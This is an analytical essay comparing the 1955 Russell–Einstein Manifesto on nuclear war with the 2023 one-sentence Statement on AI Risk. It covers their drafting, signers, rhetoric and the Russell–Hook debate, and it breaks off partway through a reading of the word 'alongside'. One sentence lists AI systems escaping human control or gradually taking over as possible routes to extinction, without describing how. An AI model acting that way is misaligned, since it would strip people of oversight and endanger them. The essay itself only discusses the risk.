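# "Remember your humanity" and "a global priority": two ways of warning about nuclear weapons and AI

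## What do the two warnings say, and how were they written?

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto is a warning about nuclear war that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. Ten scientists signed it with him, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of three of the leading AI companies. Both groups believed that a technology might cause human extinction and wanted people far outside their own professions to take the danger seriously, but they went about it in very different ways.

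The two warnings differ partly in framing, the choice of which features of a matter to emphasize, which suggests what the problem is and who should deal with it. For example, describing the hydrogen bomb as a stronger weapon suggests that it is a matter for generals, while describing it as a poison that drifts across borders makes it a problem for everyone. Russell and his co-signers made a shared-humanity appeal, asking people to judge the danger as human beings and not as members of a nation, party or creed. The 2023 statement uses a risk-prioritization framing, which places a danger among other major risks and calls for a matching share of attention and effort.

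### The bomb, the dust and the Cold War

An atomic bomb of the kind that destroyed Hiroshima gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat from such a bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei, which releases far more energy. Because hydrogen fuel doesn't start a chain reaction on its own, however much of it is packed together, some scientists in the 1950s saw no theoretical limit to the size of the weapon.

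On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Bravo. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the yield as 15 megatons, 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners had expected 6 megatons. Radioactive fallout came down over roughly 7,000 square miles, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. About five hours after the blast, a powder began to fall on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, where many people took it for snow, played in it and ate it. The powder had already reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, some 80 miles east of the test site and outside the danger zone the Americans had marked. One of the 23 crew members later died.

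The amount of radioactivity puzzled Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and would later sign the manifesto. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalled with some embarrassment that he had repeated the official account on BBC television in April 1954, saying that a hydrogen bomb was a thousand times worse than the Hiroshima bomb in heat and blast but hardly worse in radioactivity. A few months later a Japanese scientist, Yasushi Nishiwaki, showed him measurements from the *Lucky Dragon* that did not fit this account. Rotblat worked out that the bomb must have had a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion split layers of uranium-238 and multiplied the fallout by nearly the same factor as the blast. He kept Russell informed of his work and published the finding although the British government tried to stop him.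 The manifesto's central physical claim, that the threat to the species comes from the dust and not the blast, therefore rested on work that was only months old.

The political setting was the Cold War between the Communist states around the Soviet Union and the Western states around the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1954 both sides were testing hydrogen bombs. Disarmament talks had stalled. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes how the Soviet side wanted to ban nuclear weapons first, while the United States and its allies, who had the larger nuclear arsenal, insisted on inspection before any disarmament. The Soviet Union had more soldiers, so the West also wanted "balanced" cuts in conventional forces, while Moscow proposed that all sides cut theirs by the same proportion.

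Even admitting the danger was risky. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would destroy world civilisation. Other Soviet leaders countered that only capitalist civilisation would collapse. The charge of defeatism weakened him, and he lost his post the following February. Five months later, Russell and his co-signers asked every government to make much the same admission.

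### What the signers of 1955 asked for

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is about 1,200 words long, including its resolution, and has three notes at the end. Its opening sentence calls for scientists to meet in conference to appraise the perils of weapons of mass destruction and discuss a draft resolution. Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of the manifesto, reproduces the full text.

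The signers then say they speak "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as human beings. They acknowledge that almost everyone who is politically aware has strong feelings about the struggle between Communism and anti-Communism, but ask readers to set those feelings aside and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species". They promise to use no word that would appeal to one group over another. They urge readers to stop asking which steps would bring victory to their own side, because they say no such steps exist any longer, and to ask instead which steps would prevent a war that must be disastrous to all.

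Russell built the manifesto's account of the bomb around something he thought most people misunderstood, that fallout was a greater danger than the destruction of cities. Hydrogen bombs could obliterate cities, but the loss of everyone in London, New York and Moscow would be "one of the minor disasters", from which the world might recover in a few centuries. A bomb exploded near the ground or under water sends radioactive particles into the upper air. These sink gradually as a deadly dust or rain, and nobody knew how far they might spread. The signers therefore reported that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They wrote that no expert says the worst is certain, but that the experts say it is possible and nobody can rule it out. They added that the experts' views did not seem to depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most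 gloomy".

Russell and his co-signers then ask readers to choose. People can "put an end to the human race", or they can "renounce war". The signers think choosing well is hard because abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", and because the word "mankind" is so abstract that people do not feel that the danger is to themselves and their children. People therefore hope that war can continue if governments ban the new weapons, a hope the signers call illusory. Once a war began, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. The signers would still welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, since it would lower tension and reduce the fear of a surprise attack, "though only as a first step".

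The same doubt might apply to a promise never to go to war, and the signers seem to answer it in the resolution by asking for something other than a promise. They urge governments "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot further their purposes, and therefore to settle their disputes peacefully. If both sides believed that, they would have less need to trust each other's word. The appeal that people remember, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest," comes just before the resolution. The signers write that the way to a new Paradise is open if people can do this, and that they face "the risk of universal death" if they cannot.

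Two of the eleven signers attached notes. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French chemist and a member of the Communist Party, wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the phrase about renouncing war. He also wanted it understood that all countries would agree to the limits on sovereignty and that these would serve the interests of all. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, accepted the passage on reducing armaments only if it meant "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". Muller's "balanced" matched the Western position in the disarmament talks. Joliot-Curie's addition limits the renunciation to wars between states, so, read literally, it does not cover revolutions or civil wars.

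### From a Christmas broadcast to Caxton Hall

The manifesto began as a radio talk. Russell, who was 82 and had won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950, had been asking the BBC since the summer of 1954 for time to speak about the hydrogen bomb. *Man's Peril* (McMaster University, 2019), an annotated edition of the talk, recounts that the plan nearly collapsed in November, when a producer told him he would be one of three speakers representing three generations, alongside a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister. Russell replied that he wanted to make a solemn appeal to mankind to turn back from suicide, and that for a stunt the BBC could easily find "some old man who will do". The BBC gave way. He dictated the text to his wife Edith in early December, and between six and seven million people heard the talk on 23 December 1954, straight after the nine o'clock news. The Spectator's review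 column *Television and Radio* (1954) called it "infinitely more disturbing than *1984*".

Much of the manifesto, including its closing appeal, already appears in "Man's Peril". In the dictated manuscript, Russell first spoke as "man to men" and told his listeners to remember their "manhood", then changed these to "human being to human beings" and "humanity".

The broadcast made a different practical proposal, though. Russell compared the two blocs to duellists who both fear death but won't say so in case they look like cowards. Only friends of both men can help, by suggesting a settlement that both can accept at the same moment. Russell wanted neutral countries to act as the friends. They would appoint a commission of neutral experts to report on the effects of a war with hydrogen bombs, then invite the great powers to agree or disagree with its findings. An early draft named India's government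 as an example.

Russell received many letters, most of them friendly. In January 1955 Joliot-Curie, who presided over the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, wrote to ask him to support an international scientific conference that would prepare a statement. Russell preferred, as Bone recounts, "a declaration by a small number of eminent men", and told him that the signers must not all share the same politics. He made the same point to Einstein in February. Einstein replied that politically aligned people such as Joliot-Curie could take part if people from the other camp balanced them, and he left the drafting to Russell.

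Russell drafted by marking up a typescript of "Man's Peril", which makes it possible to compare the two texts line by line. Several of the claims came down a step:

- In the broadcast a bomb could be 25,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and in the manifesto 2,500 times. McMaster University's editors point to a remark by the American physicist Ralph Lapp, who had observed in May 1954 that returns diminish above about fifty megatons, or 2,500 Hiroshimas. On that scale the broadcast figure would have meant a bomb of 500 megatons, more than thirty times the size of Bravo.
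- A war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race in December. By July it "might quite possibly" do so.
- The broadcast ended with the warning that, if people could not forget their quarrels, nothing lay before them "but universal death". In the manifesto it became "the risk of universal death".

Other changes suited the move from one speaker to eleven signers. On the radio, Russell had supported his bleak warning with quotations from two retired air marshals and from Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society. He cut these, presumably because the signers could now supply the authority themselves. He replaced the commission of neutrals with the scientists' conference. He also left out his remark that he would not want to avert war by "an abject submission of the West", which a Communist could hardly have signed. The paragraph welcoming a ban on nuclear weapons as a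 first step is new. Russell had repeatedly opposed the pro-Soviet peace movement's demand for such a ban, so the paragraph reads as a concession, though the one before it keeps his old objection. The manifesto is harsher than the broadcast in one passage, because it includes a sentence from the radio script that Russell seems to have skipped on air, about listeners and those they loved being in danger of "perishing agonizingly".

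On 5 April 1955 Russell sent Einstein the text and a list of fifteen other people who might sign. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 118893* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, identifies this as the text Einstein agreed to sign. Einstein replied on 11 April. His letter, the subject of McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, contains only that sentence, his approval of the proposed names and greetings. He died a week later. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and assumed the project was over, because he had counted on Einstein's name to bring in the others. He found Einstein's letter waiting when he reached his hotel.

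Five of the fifteen eventually signed: Joliot-Curie, the physicists Max Born, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa, and Leopold Infeld, a physicist in Communist Poland. Rotblat, Muller, the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist Linus Pauling also signed, while several others whom Russell approached refused. Joliot-Curie wanted changes that Russell would not accept, and after a go-between failed to resolve the dispute, Joliot-Curie sent his deputy to London to finish the negotiations. By then Russell had a strong reason not to change the main text, because Einstein had signed it and had since died, so he could not approve a new wording. That may well be why the remaining differences went into notes.

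For the launch, Russell booked a small room in Caxton Hall, Westminster, fearing that few reporters would be interested. Word spread, and he ended up with the largest hall in the building, which was full on the day. He asked Rotblat to take the chair in case of technical questions about the bomb. In the rush to finish the list of signatories, he had left out Born's name, which he later corrected. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, counts the manifesto as the first joint declaration against nuclear and world war by Communist and non-Communist scientists. Blitz compares it with a declaration that Nobel laureates issued from Mainau, Germany, that same month. Fifty-two laureates eventually signed the Mainau declaration, but Einstein and Communist scientists were not among them, and it had less impact.

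### Twenty-two words

By the spring of 2023, millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed it. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter, so that more people could agree to it.

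In the 22 words of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they add two examples with the words "such as pandemics and nuclear war". A short preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that the statement is meant to make this easier and show how many experts share the concern.

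Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, had left Google that month to speak more freely. The sentence then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such worries only in private.

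Hendrycks also said the sentence contains no remedy because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the particular risks or what to do. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose, because a long menu "dilutes the message". A week earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and one of the signers, and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the sentence did not include this proposal. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* promptly pointed out that the sentence did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible.

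The organisers put some of what they left out of the sentence into the publicity. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than any in the statement itself. In the same document, Hendrycks compared the moment with the early years of atomic physics and said that AI researchers needed the conversations that nuclear scientists had held before anyone built the bomb. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Besides AI researchers and executives, the signers included philosophers, legal scholars, economists, climate scientists and people who study pandemics or nuclear weapons.

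### The two texts side by side

| | Russell–Einstein Manifesto | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 July 1955 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 1,200 words, plus three notes | 22 words, plus a short preamble |
| Signers at release | 11 (Born's name missing from the first version) | More than 350 |
| Occupations of signers | Seven physicists, two chemists, a geneticist and a philosopher | Mostly AI researchers, engineers and executives, with academics from other fields and some public figures |
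| Issuing body | None; Russell called the press conference himself | Center for AI Safety |

Russell and Hendrycks both sought signatures from people who agreed on a danger but not on the remedy. Russell kept the remedy he proposed in the text, chose signers whose politics would balance, and recorded in notes the points he could not settle with them. About five months after the first letters, he had eleven names. Hendrycks and his colleagues cut every point on which signers might disagree, which let them collect hundreds of names, including those of rivals racing to build the technology.

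## How does the appeal to shared humanity try to persuade?

"Remember your humanity, and forget the rest" comes at the end of an argument, much of which would work even on a reader who felt no warmth towards mankind. Russell wanted reasons that anybody could accept. In the outline he dictated for the 1954 broadcast, published by McMaster University, he planned to say "only what should appeal equally to all" and described the question as "not who shall dominate, but should there be any human beings".

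### The steps of the argument

Russell and his co-signers reason roughly like this:

1. Set aside your feelings about Communism and the world's other quarrels.
2. Consider yourself a member of a biological species, whose disappearance nobody can want.
3. A war with hydrogen bombs might end that species, because the fallout could spread far beyond the targets.
4. Both sides would make hydrogen bombs once a great war began, whatever they had promised, so banning the weapons does not remove the danger.
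5. Neither side can therefore gain by such a war.
6. So mankind must renounce war, and governments must settle their disputes peacefully.

The argument rests mainly on the claims about fallout and broken promises. If they are true, a fervent Communist or anti-Communist already has a reason to avoid war, because it would destroy whatever he was fighting for. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) called a war between the blocs folly "even from the narrowest point of view of self-interest". On that view, people can conclude that war should be avoided without thinking about the species.

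Russell had at least two reasons for starting with the species anyway. First, appeals to self-interest don't work on partisans who would rather see everyone die than let the other side win. Russell thought Hitler was one by the end of the war. Second, he saw the two sides as duellists who each want a settlement but dare not say so. In the broadcast he turned to neutral countries because they could describe the disaster without anyone accusing them of "appeasement". The 1955 plan did not rely on neutral countries, and the signers admitted that most of them were "not neutral in feeling". By speaking as human beings, they took on the neutrals' role and invited readers to do the same while judging the danger.

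The argument has a gap near the end. The signers ask whether mankind will renounce war, but their evidence concerns a war with hydrogen bombs, and their resolution mentions only "a world war". To justify renouncing all war, they would need to show that small wars tend to grow into nuclear ones. The Nobel laureates who met at Mainau that month did claim this, in a declaration that Russell later reprinted. The laureates called it self-deception to suppose that countries could still settle minor conflicts with traditional weapons, since no nation in extreme danger would deny itself any weapon it could make. This has proved wrong as a universal rule, since the Korean War had ended two years earlier without a nuclear attack and countries have fought many conventional wars since. But the signers' fear would still come true if even one small war escalated.

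### One word with two meanings

"Humanity" can mean the human species, or it can mean kindness or compassion, so the word let Russell ask readers both to think of themselves as one species and to be kind. He had first dictated "manhood", which would have been an odd choice because duellists fight to prove their manhood.

In "Remember your humanity", "humanity" can mean both the human species and compassion. The species includes the enemy, and nobody can leave it. But belonging to it does not tell anyone how to behave, since a general who orders a nuclear attack belongs as much as a pacifist does. Compassion does affect behaviour, though people usually feel it most for those close to them. A reader who hears both meanings is being asked to feel compassion for the whole species. The word "your" also helps. A few paragraphs earlier, the signers had written of "a dimly apprehended humanity",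 something distant that people find hard to care about. In the closing appeal, humanity is something the reader already has and might lose touch with.

The signers rest their case for renouncing war on what hydrogen bombs do. The double meaning of "humanity" supplies a motive for people who accept that case and still feel nothing. A sceptic could call it a pun used in place of an argument, because belonging to one species does not prove that two people should care about each other, and the word makes that missing step easy to overlook. This is fair as a point of logic, but the case for renouncing war does not depend on the double meaning.

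Russell had supplied more of that motive directly in the broadcast. He spoke of the secrets people had discovered in the stars and the atom, and of the "sublimity of feeling" some had shown in art, literature and religion, which made the species worth preserving. He asked whether the race was "so incapable of impartial love" that all this must end. He added that the animals would die too, and that nobody could accuse them of Communism or anti-Communism. The manifesto omits all of this and says only that the species has had "a remarkable history" and might look forward to happiness, knowledge and wisdom. Its closing sentence therefore has to supply more of the motive in 1955 than it did on the radio.

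### Persuading by identification

Five years before the manifesto, the American literary theorist Kenneth Burke had described the kind of persuasion Russell was attempting. In *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950), Burke kept the old idea of rhetoric as persuasion but made "identification" his central term, and according to *Keywords for Rhetoric and Communication Studies* he was the first to use the word in this sense. A speaker identifies with an audience by showing that they share something, such as an origin, an interest or a way of talking, as when a politician tells farmers that he grew up on a farm. Listeners who feel that the speaker is one of them are more willing to share his beliefs, and they may not notice why. Burke connected identification with division, because a speaker has no need to proclaim unity to people who are already united.

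The manifesto repeatedly puts its signers on the same level as its readers. They introduce themselves as "members of the species Man", although readers would take them seriously because they were famous scientists. "We appeal, as human beings, to human beings" uses the same noun for the speakers and the listeners. An appeal from scientists to the public would have described the situation more accurately, but it would have put the signers above their readers. The signers also identify with partisans by admitting that most of them are not neutral. They too have strong loyalties, which they are managing to set aside.

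Russell also revised his lists of people. On the radio he had named several conflicts besides the Cold War, including those between Jews and Arabs and between Indians and Pakistanis. The manifesto mentions only the struggle over Communism and "minor conflicts" in general. Naming a conflict invites people to take sides, so the shorter version suited an appeal meant to offend no group. In the first dictated draft, a settlement had to satisfy people "whether Asian or European", and Russell later added "or American".

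*Keywords for Rhetoric and Communication Studies* warns that identification always leaves somebody out. People who bond over where they come from isolate those from elsewhere, and no single thing can link everyone. Shared humanity looks like an exception, because every possible reader is human. Burke noticed, in an essay on Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, that people who can unite on nothing else can unite against a common enemy. Russell found a common enemy that was not a group of people when he urged East and West to stop treating each other as the enemy and "view the H-bomb as the common enemy of both".

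Still, the exception is only partial. The historian Jason Dawsey, writing in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* (2023), calls what Russell wanted a "species consciousness", a solidarity with other humans whatever their nation or ideology. People who believed that Communism crushed humane feeling had trouble accepting an identity they would share equally with Communists. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes sceptical and hostile reactions, some from scientists who had declined to sign, who could not or would not see the Cold War being overcome in this way. Critics with other politics had a different complaint, that talk of one humanity hides how unequally responsibility is divided.

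### The trouble with "mankind"

Russell saw a weakness in his own method, and the signers admit it when they write that the term "mankind" feels "vague and abstract".

The textual notes to the broadcast show that Russell added this passage late. On 16 December 1954, a week before he went on air, he told the producer that he had prepared an extra page to "make the length right". He began the new material, which he dictated to his wife, by remarking that war had existed for ages, that habits of thought were adapted to it and that some men found it a delightful adventure. He struck this out and kept the part about "mankind". He first wrote that people could scarcely "apprehend" the danger, then changed the verb to "realize in imagination". The new wording describes the problem better, because someone can know what a hydrogen bomb does without ever picturing it falling on their own street.

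The signers' remedy is to make the danger personal by speaking of children and grandchildren, and of "those whom they love". Apart from the signers, though, the only particular people in the text are the Japanese fishermen, who are not named. Dawsey names one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, the *Lucky Dragon* crew member who died some months after the test.

This remedy is in tension with the opening request. The signers first ask readers to consider themselves *only* as members of a species, and then, because that moves people too little, they appeal to love of family, one of the most partial loyalties. The two requests need not conflict. Nearly everyone on both sides of the Cold War loved somebody, and fallout threatened all of those people, so each reader's private fear led to the same conclusion. But the signers invoke the species only to show readers whose lives are at stake, and rely on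 love of family to make them care. Psychologists have since tried to measure whether people can come to care about all humanity directly.

The appeal also tries to motivate people through hope. McMaster University quotes Russell calling the broadcast a "new dirge for the human race", but both the broadcast and the manifesto end by offering a choice between death and "a new Paradise". Dawsey finds this optimism astounding so soon after the Second World War and the Holocaust, and adds that many later critics of nuclear weapons gave up this faith in progress.

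### "One world" and a new way of thinking

The request to "think in a new way" resembles one Einstein made in 1946. That year, according to the US National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*, he and the physicist Leo Szilard created the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to teach the public about nuclear danger. In May, Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for money. He wanted $200,000 for a national campaign to tell people "that a new type of thinking is essential" if mankind was to survive, according to the *New York Times* report in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*. Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023) quotes his line that the unleashed power of the atom had changed everything "save our modes of thinking".

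The remark has since become a general maxim. WIST, a website that traces quotations, lists half a dozen loose versions, most of which say that we cannot solve problems with the thinking that created them. Einstein meant something more specific, that people still thought in terms of national defence when no nation could defend itself. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) made this point in a fundraising letter, which said that atomic energy could not be fitted into "the outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms" because there was no secret and no defence.

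Einstein's new thinking led him to call for a new institution. *One World or None*, a cheap paperback by the atomic scientists and others, sold more than 100,000 copies after it appeared in early 1946. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* quotes his chapter, in which he saw "only one way out", a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. He thought one American, one Briton and one Russian should negotiate the terms of a world government with power over all military matters, and he had no hope of achieving it gradually. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that other scientists disliked his talk of keeping the bomb's "secret" in the meantime, since they had shown that only the manufacturing process was secret and would not stay secret for long. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein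 and the Problem of War* describes him calling for stronger global governance until he died.

Einstein and Linus Pauling, both trustees of the Emergency Committee, went on to sign the manifesto. Russell had already used the line about thinking in a new way on the radio before he wrote to Einstein about a joint statement, so Einstein did not add it to the manifesto. Russell may have been echoing the famous telegram, or he may have reached the idea independently. In his outline for the talk, people need new ways of thinking and feeling once they have renounced war. In the finished talk and the manifesto, they need these first, in order to renounce it.

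The 1955 manifesto reduces the world government Einstein had wanted to "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". That made the text easier to sign on both sides of the Iron Curtain. But it also made the manifesto rely almost entirely on people changing their minds, which left it open to objection from anyone who doubted that they should change them in this way.

### Does anything matter more than survival?

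Sidney Hook, an American philosopher at New York University, was such a doubter. He had once been a Marxist but was by then a determined anti-Communist. In *The nature of liberal civilization*, a conversation with Russell that the BBC presented, he defined a liberal civilisation as one with a free market of ideas. He thought that Communist rule would destroy this, and that it was worth risking a nuclear war to prevent it.

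Hook and Russell argued the point in *The New Leader*, an anti-Communist magazine published in New York. By 1958 Russell had gone further than the manifesto, saying that if the Communists refused controlled nuclear disarmament, he would rather the West disarmed alone, even if that led to Communist domination. Hook attacked this in "Foreign Policy for Survival" on 7 April, and BRACERS's *Record Detail for 6733* (2004) shows that the magazine sent Russell the issue three days later. Russell answered in May, and the magazine printed a rejoinder from Hook after his article. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists the July pairing of Russell's "Freedom to Survive" with Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" in the magazine.

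Hook's moral argument was that staying alive is not the highest good. People have often chosen to die for freedom, we admire them for it, and someone who will do anything to survive will end up betraying everything else. His strategic argument was that announcing a preference for surrender makes surrender likely, because the other side then only has to make threats. He thought that if the West showed it would fight, it would probably keep both peace and freedom.

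Russell's fullest reply is a chapter of *Has Man a Future?* called "Liberty or Death?", after the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for one or the other. Russell agreed that dying for a cause can be noble, provided that the cause is good and the death promotes it. Henry's death might have promoted liberty for others, but a nuclear war could not, because it might leave nobody alive, or a few bands of looters, or at best a harsh government rationing food in the ruins. He also argued that tyrannies end. However bad a Communist or anti-Communist world might be, later generations could improve it, but neither system "can be built upon a world of corpses". And he asked what right the two blocs had to kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel, suggesting that a democrat would ask for their consent.

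On Russell's behalf, I think that last question is the hardest for Hook to answer, because a person who chooses death before slavery ordinarily chooses only for himself.

 Patrick Henry offered his own life, whereas a government that risks nuclear war offers everyone's, including those of people not yet born.

Hook (1962) gave a better answer to the claim that tyrannies end, arguing in *Partisan Review* that a Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons would differ from earlier tyrannies. Resistance movements under Hitler had drawn strength from countries that were still free or still fighting him, but no such countries would remain. Communist dictatorships also set up fake underground groups to catch real resisters. And the government could order a region to hand over its resisters or face destruction, and everyone who had favoured disarming to avoid annihilation would have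 the same reason to obey. Russell later conceded that Hook could have found plenty of examples against him and that history could not decide the matter. He relied instead on hope, since a living world has some chance of becoming better. He admitted this was not a logical argument but expected most people to find it convincing.

The Soviet regime softened, and it collapsed 33 years after Russell's exchange with Hook, much as Russell would have expected. This does not refute Hook, because he was writing about a Communist government with no powerful rivals, and the Soviet regime still had them when it collapsed.

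Much of Russell and Hook's disagreement was about probabilities. Suppose that relying on nuclear deterrence carries a probability *p* of extinction, and that disarming unilaterally carries a probability *q* of lasting tyranny. If *E* and *T* are how bad those outcomes are, disarming is the better gamble only when *q* × *T* is smaller than *p* × *E*. (This leaves out the chance of tyranny under deterrence and of war after disarmament.) Someone can agree with Russell that extinction is far worse than tyranny and still side with Hook if *p* is small enough. Russell thought it was large. He wrote in 1961 that an unintended nuclear war was not very probable in any given month but became "almost a certainty" as the months and years went by. A steady risk of 1% a month would add up to about 70% over ten years.

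### What "forget the rest" asks of a reader

In context, the signers' "forget the rest" refers to "our quarrels", and they still expect the issues between East and West to be decided somehow, only without war. Taken literally, the phrase would mean giving up every conviction except the wish that the species survive, and Hook would be right to refuse. Russell had been clearer on the radio, where he asked listeners to set their feelings aside "for the moment". The manifesto omits those three words, which makes it sound more absolute than the talk it came from.

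The sentence also does not commit anyone to disarming alone. The signers want both East and West to understand that war cannot settle their disputes, and Russell had told his radio audience that it was "emphatically not enough" for one side to understand this. Someone who signed in 1955 could therefore have taken Hook's side in 1958 without contradiction.

Readers do have to accept that no political victory is worth a serious risk of human extinction. Russell, like Hook, valued more than survival. In *Has Man a Future?* he imagined the last man pleading for the species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead, on the grounds of knowledge, art and love, and what people might yet make of them. Russell thought these goods could return after a tyranny but not after extinction.

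*Liberty or Death*, an essay on foreign policy and Christian conscience from about 1960, objects to choices of this sort. It argues that when a writer strips away the politics, the moral choice becomes easy, and "we must all be pacifists". The criticism applies to Russell's question, "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?", as much as to the slogan about liberty and death. Governments mostly choose between policies that make war somewhat more or less likely, so they need some idea of how large the danger is.

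The manifesto's signers did try to say how large the danger was. In the version that Pugwash reproduces, five of the sixteen paragraphs before the resolution describe what the bombs do and what the experts think. They report the experts' judgement that the worst is possible, but they give no figure and do not compare the bomb with any other danger. The manifesto and the 2023 statement both rely on informed people who believe that extinction is possible. Russell used most of his 1,200 words to say how readers should see themselves given that possibility, while Hendrycks and his colleagues used their 22 to say how high the risk should rank.

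## What does it mean to call AI extinction a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war?

Not all signatories of the 2023 statement understood its ranking of AI in the same way. Two days after its release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he thought it posed a risk similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Headline writers at the *New York Times* and the BBC had picked out the word "extinction", and Schneier admitted that he should have paid more attention to it.

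### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller. Someone who wants to keep building powerful AI with better safeguards can agree to "mitigating" as easily as someone who wants to stop. People can mitigate most dangers by making them less likely or less harmful, as vaccines do in a pandemic. Extinction can't be made less harmful, so mitigating it can only mean making it less likely.

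The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists without specifying its size. One signer might put the chance at one in ten thousand and another at one in two. Someone replying to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, complained that the signers had stopped just short of acknowledging a "nontrivial probability". People who doubted there was any risk worth discussing had to reject the premise, as in *Existential Risk?*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI that called for a conversation about "realistic risks" instead. The phrase also covers any route to extinction, whether AI systems escape human control, people use them as weapons, or the systems gradually take over everything humans need to survive.

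The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a" global priority, so there can be others. "Global" makes sense because countries share the benefits of safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, called reducing the risk of disaster a global public good, meaning that every country gains from it whether or not it helped to pay, so each tends to invest too little. "Priority" is less clear, since giving one thing priority means giving something else less, and the signers did not say what. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes objected that reducing the risk of extinction by *anything* should be a global priority. If so, the case for singling out AI depends on how likely it is to cause extinction.

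The signers group AI extinction with "other societal-scale risks", which can be far less severe than extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people and would easily count as one, although most of humanity survived it. A signer therefore doesn't have to believe that a pandemic or a nuclear war could end the species. But the comparison is lopsided, because it sets the worst thing AI could do beside pandemics and nuclear wars of every size. An even comparison would match extinction from AI with extinction from nuclear war, or AI disasters of all sizes with pandemics of all sizes.

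The words "such as" leave the list open, and several readers noticed that climate change was missing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Center also posted its *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reader was surprised by the omission because he thought climate change was the one major danger the world was handling well. He wrote that it would not be very reassuring if AI got only as much attention as future pandemics and nuclear war. Others thought that leaving climate change out was tactically right, since many possible signers would not have put AI on a level with it, and in the United States the comparison might have drawn attacks from both left and right. Another reply argued that the omission made sense because AI, like biological and nuclear dangers, involves fewer actors and more sudden disasters than climate change does. These explanations were readers' guesses about the organisers'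 motives.

### Three readings of "alongside"

The strongest reading of "alongside" is that AI extinction is as important as the other two dangers. Roose read it this way in the *New York Times*, paraphrasing the word as "on a par with". The Center for AI Safety encouraged this reading with a press release headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Hendrycks said in the release that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that AI needed "the same level of effort".

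However, "alongside" in the statement is about what people should prioritize, while the headline is about how big the risk is and leaves out pandemics. Someone could sign the statement and reject the headline if they thought AI was less dangerous than nuclear war but had received so little attention that it deserved a place on the same agenda.

A weaker reading is that AI extinction is the same kind of danger as pandemics and nuclear war, one that crosses borders and calls for permanent institutions, though not necessarily as large. Schneier said he would put the three "in the same bucket". He also thought society could surely devote as much effort to AI risk as to future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

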